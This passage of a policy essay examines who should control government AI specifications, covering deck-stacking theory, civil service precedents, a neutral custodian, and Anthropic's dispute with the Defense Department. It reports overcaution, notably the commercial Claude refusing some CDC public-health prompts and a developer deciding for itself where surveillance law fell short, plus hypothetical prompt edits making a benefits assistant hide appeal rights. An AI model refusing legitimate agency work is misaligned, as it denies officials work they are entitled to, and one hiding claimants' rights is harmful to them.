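The people in power will write any approval law, and they have a motive to use it to constrain their successors. Political scientists have studied this motive in the design of American agencies since the 1980s. As Shapiro recounts in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that Congress imposes procedures on agencies to steer their decisions towards what the "enacting coalition" wanted. This coalition is the legislators who passed the law and, usually, the president who signed it.

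McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain why the coalition can't rely on correcting an agency after it strays. In their model, the House, the Senate and the president can each block a new law. A simplified version uses the same crime-detection system, but without a default ban. The system's priorities lie on a scale from 0, with all its effort on tax evasion, to 10, with all of it on benefit fraud. The House wants 3, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 6, and they settle on 5.

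A new president who wants 9 then moves the system to 7. Both chambers would prefer to return to 5, but he vetoes their bill because 7 is closer to what he wants. The original bargain is lost unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him. Any setting between 3 and 9 would persist in the same way, because any change would leave the president or at least one chamber worse off. If he overshoots to 10, all three would agree to lower the setting, but he would accept nothing below 8.

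The enacting coalition therefore has to protect its bargain in advance. It can require an agency to give notice and hold hearings, so that the coalition's supporters have time to object before a decision takes effect. It can also decide whose information the agency relies on and who bears the burden of proof. McCubbins and his co-authors describe this as stacking the deck for the coalition's constituents. O'Keefe's default ban would stack the deck against change, since the move from 5 to 7 would be illegal if the approval law had fixed the priorities at 5. The president would then need to win votes for the change, instead of Congress needing votes to reverse it.

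In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), the three authors, writing as McNollgast, applied the theory to the 1946 law that sets the basic procedures for federal agencies. By their account, New Deal Democrats had opposed procedural limits on agencies while Franklin Roosevelt was president, and he vetoed an earlier bill that would have imposed them. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and his supporters expected to lose the presidency. Thirteen years of Democratic control had also given them courts they could trust to apply the new procedures, so they backed the Act to "hard wire" New Deal policies against a Republican successor. McNollgast accept that the Act also protected individual rights, and suggest that procedures with such a respectable purpose are more likely to last.

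Terry Moe's 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* describes how this harms the agencies. Interest groups that win a new agency know they may soon lose their influence over it, so they ask for rigid mandates, professional staff and few political appointees. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, quotes his conclusion that winners choose structures they "would never favor on technical grounds alone". Their opponents, who also have to agree, push for structures that make the agency less effective. Under an approval law, the majority could add long lists of forbidden changes to preserve its priorities, while the minority could demand reports and appeals that slow the system down.

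How well these tactics work is less certain. McNollgast's account of 1946 rests partly on inferring motives from timing and votes. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla tests the deck-stacking claim on a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, pays doctors. He reports a result that contradicts the claim.

Even where procedures bind a new government, they may be defensible. McNollgast and Rodriguez (2008) note that scholars still disagree about whether, and how far, to prefer the enacting coalition over the current one. Every statute binds later governments until they repeal it, and few people object. The case for an approval law weakens as the law becomes more detailed. Any government could work under a ban on targeting people by party, but a fixed order of enforcement priorities is a policy that voters may have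 just rejected.

### Gridlock and the veto

Each approval would be an ordinary bill, and Congress struggles to pass those. Because of the filibuster, most bills have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance, while nominees have recently needed only a simple majority. When Joe Biden took office in 2021 and Donald Trump in 2025, each president's party controlled both chambers but had fewer than 60 senators. The minority could have kept either president from using even a good new system in a protected function.

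O'Keefe calls these concerns reasonable, but he finds it hard to imagine AI transforming the executive branch without disaster unless Congress watches it more closely. He points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major defence purchases. His research office would supply some of the missing expertise, though he admits it is unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

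The precedents show that Congress can make detailed decisions about equipment, but they give little evidence of whether it would make them fairly. In their joint agenda, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter themselves describe Congress as driven more by partisanship than by a wish to defend its own powers. The law professor Jide Nzelibe opens *Partisan Conflicts over Presidential Authority* by remarking that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Members of Congress might well approve their own president's systems and block the other party's. Letting these bills pass by a simple majority would reduce gridlock, but a party that had just won the White House and both chambers could then approve whatever it liked.

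The largest initial obstacle would be a presidential veto, because the default ban restricts the president. Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. O'Keefe mentions the veto only in passing. A president might be most willing to sign the ban when he expects the other party to win the next election, and McNollgast attribute the same reasoning to the Democrats in 1946.

Once the ban was in force, the veto would matter much less. A president who wanted a new system would need Congress to act, and Congress could refuse by doing nothing. The veto would matter again if Congress approved a system and later regretted it, because the president could block the repeal. A sunset clause would avoid this problem because the approval would expire without a new law.

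### Parliamentary systems

A vote restrains the government less in a parliamentary system, where a prime minister usually holds office because a majority of the legislature supports him. If Britain had a scheme like O'Keefe's, Andy Burnham's ministers could ask Labour's majority in the House of Commons to pass a bill approving a new system. They could repeal the ban in the same way. The political scientists Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart argue in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy* that British-style systems tend more towards winner-takes-all results than presidential ones.

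A vote could still be useful in Britain. Ministers would have to describe the system in public and defend it in debate, and some of their own MPs might rebel. Coalition and minority governments would find it harder to win the vote, because a smaller party could withhold its support until ministers changed the model's instructions.

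## The view that a neutral custodian should decide, as with the civil service

Parties control both the executive and the legislature, and either branch may want the benefits assistant to favour its own side. Another option is for elected leaders to set policy while a custodian outside party control holds the specification and rules on changes to it. The minister could have the assistant announce the end of the housing supplement and offer the work programme first, but the custodian would reject an edit telling the assistant to praise her party or hide the right of appeal.

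Nobody appears to have set out this view in full for AI. The research office that O'Keefe wants would advise Congress rather than hold a specification. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether existing watchdogs, such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, could oversee the executive's AI while staying independent of the president. Most of the detail therefore has to come from the civil service, whose staff have served rival parties in turn for more than a century.

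The custodian's powers would depend on who built the model. If an agency rents a model from a company, the company owns the specification, and the custodian could control only the government's system prompt, its contract requirements and the tests a model must pass before use. If the state built the model, the custodian could also control the specification, and nobody could order new training without its approval.

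### Appointment on merit

British politicians used to fill government posts with friends and relatives. The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 recommended that an independent board examine candidates and that departments promote people on merit. The government created a Civil Service Commission the next year and made open competition the normal method of recruitment from 1870. Parliament put the merit rule into statute in 2010. Ministers still decide what officials work on, but the Commission regulates how they are hired, which makes it one of the oldest working examples of a custodian.

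The United States passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, after a man who had been refused a government job shot President James Garfield in 1881. The act introduced examinations for some federal jobs and barred superiors from firing the people who held them for refusing to give a party money or work. It covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first, but presidents could extend it to more. Several did so shortly before leaving office, which also protected the people they had appointed.

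The matching rule for a state model would be to choose and retrain it using published tests of the work it will do, none of which may reward support for a party or a leader. The benefits agency could test whether a model explains the law correctly and detects when a claimant has misunderstood a letter, but it would not be allowed to test how warmly the model describes the government's reforms.

The Trump administration recently asked human applicants a question of that kind. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets staffing rules for the federal government, had them choose one of the president's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. On September 11, 2026, a federal judge found that this "loyalty question" probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it for all but the lowest-grade federal jobs, according to the case list of a union that sued, AFGE (2026).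 OPM has since replaced the question. An agency could ask competing models the same question and reject those that gave unenthusiastic answers. Models have no free speech rights, so the purchasing rules would have to forbid the test.

### Service to the government of the day

Britain's best-known statement of what officials owe ministers is the Armstrong Memorandum of 1985. Sir Robert Armstrong, then head of the civil service, issued it after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, an official who had leaked papers about the sinking of an Argentine warship. Armstrong wrote that civil servants serve the Crown, which for practical purposes means the government of the day, and that the civil service has no constitutional role separate from that government. Officials should advise honestly and then carry out the minister's lawful decision. If an official objects on grounds of conscience and senior colleagues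 can't settle the matter, the official must either carry out the instruction or resign, and keep quiet either way. Officials must also act so that a future government of another party could trust them.

A state model's version could read: "Carry out the lawful policy of current ministers as well as you carried out their predecessors'. Do nothing for them that would give the next government reason to distrust you." The work programme passes this test, but the slogan about working families probably fails, because an opposition that had heard the assistant repeat it for four years would want to replace the assistant on taking office.

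Armstrong's memorandum is an awkward precedent for a custodian, though, because it gives officials no power to overrule ministers. A custodian that could block edits to the specification would have more authority than any civil servant, and would be closer to a regulator such as the UK Statistics Authority, which Parliament set up under a 2007 law and which publicly criticizes ministers who misuse official figures.

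A milder arrangement could follow British spending rules. When the top official in a department thinks that a spending decision is improper or poor value, he can ask the minister for a written direction. If she gives one, the spending goes ahead, the auditors receive a copy of the direction, and the government normally publishes it. A custodian could similarly object to an edit and let it through only if the minister signed a public instruction. This would ease one of the main worries about putting an outside board in charge, because the minister would find it hard to blame the custodian for the assistant's answers.

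### Before an election and after a handover

In the weeks before a British general election, ministers stay in office and carry on essential business, but put off major appointments, large contracts and new long-term commitments. Departments also hold back publicity that could influence voters. The United States has no national equivalent. Its Hatch Act of 1939 restricts the partisan activity of federal employees all year round, but an outgoing president can keep issuing orders until the inauguration, more than ten weeks after the vote.

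The rule for a state model could be: "From the start of the campaign until the new government takes office, change nothing except to repair a fault, protect security or reflect law already made. Publish every exception." This would be easy to enforce, because engineers can lock a system prompt and record every attempt to edit it. The rule should also cover changes of leader between elections, such as the four weeks after Keir Starmer resigned as Labour leader and before Andy Burnham became prime minister. An assistant like GOV.UK Chat would need a similar limit on the pages it answers from. Otherwise an official could change its answers by putting a slogan on one of those pages, without touching the prompt.

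British convention keeps a new government from reading the private papers of a predecessor from another party, including officials' advice and ministers' arguments with each other. The Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, controls access. The convention lets officials advise frankly without worrying that the minister's opponents will read the advice after the next election. The officials stay on and remember what they wrote, but they are expected not to disclose it to the new ministers.

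A model with the old advice in its search index would return it to any new minister who had access and asked. The rule would therefore be to keep ministers' questions, drafts and advice in a separate store, never train on them, and have the custodian seal the store when the governing party changes. The specification, the record of changes and the published reasons should stay open. Otherwise a new minister who found a strange instruction in the system prompt could not tell whether it was a favour to the last government's friends or a fix for a serious error.

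### Giving reasons for a change of policy

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to an agency that had reversed itself after an election. The road safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts under President Carter, then scrapped the requirement under President Reagan, mainly because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach. The justices ruled that the agency had to give a reasoned explanation for dropping a rule, just as for making one, and that it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the ruling, added that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess a policy's costs and benefits.

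*Fox* (2009) set out how much explanation a reversal needs. The broadcasting regulator had begun to treat even a single swear word on television as a possible violation, and the Court accepted the change 5–4. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It owes a fuller explanation if it now contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

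Much of the ruling in *Regents* (2020) was based on people's reliance on an existing policy. The first Trump administration had tried to end a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Both sides accepted that the administration could end the programme, but the Court ruled, again by 5–4, that it had done so unlawfully. Officials hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while withdrawing the benefits attached to it, or how people had come to rely on the programme. The Court also refused to consider reasons that officials gave after they had decided to end it.

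The most useful rule these cases offer for a state model is that, before any change, whoever makes it must publish the old text, the new text, the reason, the alternatives considered and who may have relied on the old behaviour. Under this rule, reasons given later do not count.

This rule would probably block the minister's edit telling the assistant never to discuss earlier rates. Her reason is that old figures mislead people, but she hasn't considered letting the assistant give an old rate, with its dates, to anyone who asks for it. Nor has she considered claimants whom the agency underpaid. The rule might allow the slogan, because the minister can say openly that the assistant used to leave out the purpose of the reform and that claimants should know it. Blocking the slogan would require the rule about keeping the next government's trust.

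Judges sometimes examine whether the government's stated reason for a decision is the real one, which would help in spotting a politicized rewrite. In September 2026 a judge reinstated a union contract covering about 30,000 prison staff after finding that the Bureau of Prisons had given a pretext for cancelling it, according to the American Federation of Government Employees, whose members brought the case.

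However, the existing duty to give reasons probably wouldn't cover many edits. It applies to agencies, not to the president personally, and courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences. An edit to a system prompt may not qualify, so the duty would have to be extended by law or contract. Officials could also comply in form only, since a language model can draft a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds. The custodian would have to check the stated reasons against tests of the model run before and after the change.

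### What staff turnover does to public services

Civil service protections are supposed to keep services running well when power changes hands. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco tested this in Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many local officials. They compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. These towns should be alike in most other respects, so a later difference between them is probably due to the change of party.

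Towns with a new party in office replaced more of their staff, both managers and ordinary workers, across several services. Test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores did not fall in local schools that the mayor didn't control. This suggests that the drop came through the town's control of its schools rather than from wider local upheaval, and staffing changes are the most likely cause.

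Keeping the same staff also has a drawback. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Career officials, unlike political appointees, stayed when the president's party changed, so at any time many of them were working for a president from the other party. The researchers then followed individual procurement officers, who manage government contracts, through changes of president. When an officer's politics differed from the president's, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were 8% higher than the average overrun. They think low morale is the most likely explanation.

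Neither result carries over directly to AI, because an election result doesn't demotivate a model and a replacement model doesn't need a year to get to know the pupils. The Brazilian result is more relevant to the people who maintain the model. If a new government dismissed the team that knew why each line was in the system prompt, the assistant could get worse even with the same model.

### Many officials, one model

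If an AI assistant that answered benefit calls were told to hide the right of appeal, every copy would follow the order at once. If 5,000 officials were given the same order and only 1% of them objected, 50 people might refuse, complain to a lawyer or phone a newspaper. Others would forget the order or ignore it when a caller was in distress.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human officials also have consciences, and legal protection if they refuse to break the law. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up. The three scholars expect government AI to keep such secrets by default, because its builders will design it to.

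A new president can clear out a small, important office in a day. Two days after President Trump's second inauguration, his national security adviser summoned about 160 career staff at the National Security Council to a call and told them to work from home while the White House reviewed who fitted the president's agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council staffers* (2025). They were experts on loan from agencies such as the State Department and the CIA. About 160 people knew of the decision at once and the press reported it the same day, whereas an edit to a system prompt might involve three people.

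The existing protections depend heavily on officials being people, as a case from the autumn of 2025 shows. During a government shutdown, the US Department of Education put partisan messages about the shutdown into its employees' automatic email replies. The union AFGE sued, arguing that the department was forcing career staff to deliver a political message, and a judge permanently barred the practice that November. The union won by relying on its members' right not to speak for a party. If the department had put the same message in a chatbot's prompt instead, no employee would have been made to say it, and it is unclear who could have sued on those grounds.

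The duty to give reasons carries over best, since it applies to the change regardless of who carries it out. The election freeze carries over too, and is easier to enforce on software than on people. Sealing a previous government's papers works as long as the model isn't trained on them. Selection on merit becomes riskier, because a badly chosen model repeats the same mistake on every call, while a bad hire affects one desk and a department of 5,000 people has many different blind spots. The custodian would therefore have to test each model thoroughly before approving it.

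Armstrong's rule of loyalty to the government of the day is the hardest to transfer to a model. Such loyalty is tolerable in people partly because they can resign, and when many do, everyone else learns that something is wrong. A model that served each government just as faithfully could not resign, so the custodian would need another source of warning, perhaps a report whenever the model declined an instruction or an edit sharply changed its answers. The custodian could also slow changes down. If the assistant took 20,000 calls a day and a new prompt applied to 2% of them in its first week, a bad edit would affect 400 calls a day while testers compared the answers.

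### Whose neutrality?

Two honest custodians could still disagree about what is neutral. When a claimant asks whether the cut to her supplement is fair, the assistant could decline to answer, summarize both parties' arguments or describe what researchers have found about who loses money. Declining helps the government avoid an awkward subject. Giving the two parties equal space helps the one with the weaker case. Describing the research may help the opposition if the findings are bad. A custodian would have to choose one of these approaches for every claimant in the country, and its members would probably be lawyers, retired officials and technologists with fairly similar careers.

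Giving each party seats on the board would make it more representative but could leave it deadlocked. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, with at most three held by any one party, and needs four votes to act. It often deadlocks. If a custodian's board deadlocked, the last government's specification would stay in force, so the party that wrote it would benefit from voting against changes.

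After *Slaughter*, a US president could probably fire the members of a federal custodian with binding powers. Congress could control the body itself, as it does the Government Accountability Office, but *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A congressional custodian could therefore inspect changes and publish its objections, but it probably couldn't block them. Britain's Parliament faces no such barrier, although a government with a majority could abolish a custodian as easily as an earlier one had created it.

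### Schedule Policy/Career

The civil service is a less secure model for a custodian than it was a few years ago. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revived a 2020 plan to move career officials who influence policy into a new category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, which makes them much easier to dismiss. The Office of Personnel Management published the final rule in February 2026. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the president signed an order on June 3 applying it to about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions.

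Under OPM's final rule, these employees lose the usual procedures before a dismissal and the right to appeal afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, the rule also cancels a right to appeal against the reclassification itself, which the Biden administration had created in 2024. Bans on political discrimination and on retaliation against whistleblowers remain. But the employing agency will now enforce them in place of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog (OPM 2026), so an official who thinks her department punished her for her politics must complain to that department.

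The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* calls the power to remove such officials for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It cites figures suggesting that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter think they could remove a serious underperformer. It also promises that agencies will fill the posts on merit, regardless of party. A government that can't dismiss a bad manager does have a problem, and it would be worse if that manager controlled an assistant used by millions.

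Giving supervisors better dismissal procedures did not require ending independent appeals altogether, though, and the list of posts extends well beyond policymakers. Bednar, a law professor who has long opposed the scheme, examined its 229-page appendix and found many posts in buying, personnel and budgets, along with epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that the list also includes chief information officers and senior staff who oversee data governance and AI. Many of the people who choose a government AI model or write its system prompt could now lose their jobs for resisting a change to it.

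A custodian's own staff might not be safe either. The order covers career employees of independent boards and commissions, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. The Partnership campaigns for a stronger civil service and calls the order part of an effort to politicize it.

So far the scheme covers far fewer employees than the 50,000 the administration first expected to move. Bednar thinks that officials began with senior posts because moving those is easiest to defend in court, and that more posts will follow. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the order, the plaintiffs argue that the order strips non-political career posts of protections Congress required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists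 the case as ongoing, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the scheme is lawful.

The administration has also claimed that the Constitution lets the president fire any federal employee, regardless of statute. Lower courts have resisted this claim. *The Voices of Federal Workers Will Not Be Silenced*, by Becker and Kolb, describes a ruling in favour of Mary Comans, the former finance chief of the federal disaster agency, whom the government dismissed without stating a cause. Becker and Kolb's organization represented her. In October 2026 another judge, Jesse Furman, wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Higher courts may rule differently, particularly after *Slaughter*.

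### The federal testing centre

The closest thing the US government has to a technical custodian is a small Commerce Department unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. It doesn't hold a specification or judge political neutrality, but it does the kind of testing a custodian would need, and both companies and officials have relied on its findings.

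In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, though the centre continued to test models internally.

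CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Information's White House source attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two unnamed former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

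Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of these accounts shows that anyone altered a test result. Critics told the Associated Press that this could happen, and that findings might be softened to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent head since the replacement director resigned after a few months.

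None of the reported steps needed a vote in Congress. The White House could remove a director, redirect the staff and stop the reports by asking. CAISSI's reports stopped by June, and Congress began asking why in August. A custodian whose main power was to publish objections would be easy to silence in the same way, unless a law required it to publish each ruling by a fixed date.

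## The view that the developer should keep the core of the specification

The case for leaving the core of the specification with the developer starts from the company's independence from the government. A president may be able to dismiss the members of a federal board, and the White House can tell a testing centre to stop publishing, but neither can replace the people at a private company who write its specification. The company would sell the same core to every government and let each one set its own policy within it, so an election would change the policy but not the core.

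For the imaginary benefits agency, the core might require the assistant to obey the law, never deceive claimants in ways that harm them, and never campaign for a party. The minister would decide the rest, including which payments the assistant mentions first. If her successor restored the housing supplement, he could put it back at the top of the list the same day. Under the core, neither minister could have the assistant hide the right of appeal.

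The developer also has a commercial reason to be even-handed. A company that wants the agency's business for ten years has to satisfy ministers from both parties, and if its model praises this government's reforms, the opposition will have grounds to cancel the contract when it takes office. This reason is weaker when one party seems likely to stay in power, or when one government buys so much that the company can't afford to lose its business.

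Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are specifications written by developers. O'Keefe's distinction between bright-line rules and good character helps show which parts of such a document could serve every government. A rule that stops a benefits assistant from helping people make nerve gas can stay in place indefinitely, because no party is likely to campaign against it. Character is harder for successive governments to share, because the developer would have to make the same judgements about neutrality as a custodian, but without any public duty to give reasons.

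### What Anthropic let the US government change

Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Defense Department provides the best public record of how a developer separates its core from what a government may adjust. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

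Anthropic loosened the safeguards and usage policy for Claude Gov, the version that the department has used since March 2025. Claude Gov's monitoring records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

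Those two bans were terms of a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. So part of what the company treated as fixed was a promise by the customer, which any later defence secretary could ask to renegotiate.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into a different limit in 2025, when the commercial version of Anthropic's model refused some of its prompts. Settings meant for the general public were too strict for public health officials, who depended on the company to relax them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

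### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The demand did not result from a change of government, since the same administration had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with the bans in place.

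Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued partly that AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address. Any supplier might make the reliability argument about its product. The surveillance argument goes further, because the company was deciding for itself where the law was out of date.

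Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. Lin later observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

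Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on March 3. The next morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and told him "I think we are very close here".

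Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Defense Department obtains AI during a war. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that the two decisions shut Anthropic out of the department's contracts but let it keep working with other agencies.

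### Two rulings on one refusal

In her final ruling, on August 27, 2026, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Undisputed evidence showed that a delivered model doesn't change, that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and that the department tests each new model before use. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

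On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The act covers interference by "any person," not only by an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The majority also found that the company's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

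The appeal judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was apparently the CDC episode. Lin had found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it, but the appeal judges took it as evidence that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

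The appeal ruling matters more for the developer's role than the contract dispute that led to it. The two bans were in a usage policy, which a company can quickly change. But if training that might make a model refuse is also a supply chain risk, the department can exclude a company because of its specification. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the decision could turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

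On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November, a permanent injunction still blocked one designation, but the other remained in force and let the department keep Claude out of its contracts.

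### The GSA clause

While the courts considered Anthropic's case, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, was drafting a clause that would have extended similar terms to AI that agencies buy through it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies and overrode any conflicting vendor terms. But the ban on refusals explicitly did not require a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

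With this exception, the vendor would have had to give up its usage policy, and probably any filters that enforced it, but would have had no duty to correct a model that had learned in training to decline certain requests. The developer's core would have remained in the model's weights after it was removed from the contract. An agency might have argued that a trained refusal was itself a vendor policy, and the draft didn't settle the point.

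The draft divided ownership much as supporters of a developer's core would want. The vendor kept its base model, and the government owned its system prompts and any version of the model customized for it. When the contract ended, the vendor would normally have to delete the prompts and customized versions from its systems.

Another provision would have mattered more after an election. It required vendors, at the government's request, to make their AI follow "to the maximum extent possible" any directive on AI that the Office of Management and Budget issued during the contract. A new president's budget director could have changed what existing vendors had to do just by issuing a memorandum. M-26-04, the 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI, is less binding on existing contracts.

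Industry objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA published a narrower one in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence is limited to the purposes and scope of each contract and to features the vendor sells commercially. Vendors don't have to disclose weights or trade secrets. If a model breaks the neutrality principles, the vendor pays to remove it only after receiving written notice and failing to fix the problem. The principles remain, but the draft no longer gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

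A licence for the commercial product suggests that agencies would accept most of the developer's specification and negotiate any exceptions. GSA invited comments on the June text until August 3, 2026. It was still a proposal then, so neither draft had settled vendors' obligations to the government.

### When a new vendor reads the same text differently

Agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's February 27 order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and that the health department told employees to identify alternatives. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, but finance and health officials lost the model too. Any replacement from another company might make different judgements, although nobody at those agencies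 had decided that it should.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, studied how far such judgement varies between models. They gathered 91 AI policies, mostly American laws and executive orders, and interviewed 24 experts to refine scoring rubrics for five policy goals: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and economic resilience. Six commercial models, given the same prompt, then scored policies from 0 to 100 on each line of the rubrics. The researchers compared these scores with the output of a reference tool, which splits each policy into 200-word passages and measures how close they are in meaning to each rubric line.

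The models generally agreed on a policy's main subject but differed on how highly they scored other subjects. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, the reference tool gave 50 for competition and 39 for economic resilience. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 gave 100 and 0. For the AI provisions of a US defence law, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 46 for safety and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost 44. China's DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 39 for national security and zero for both competition and civil rights.

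*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up article by the same researchers, includes an example closer to everyday government work. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok the Biden administration's rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI. All three identified it as a national security document. With a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audits, which Grok missed. Across the dataset, Grok put more than 80% of its total weight on a single goal over a third of the time.

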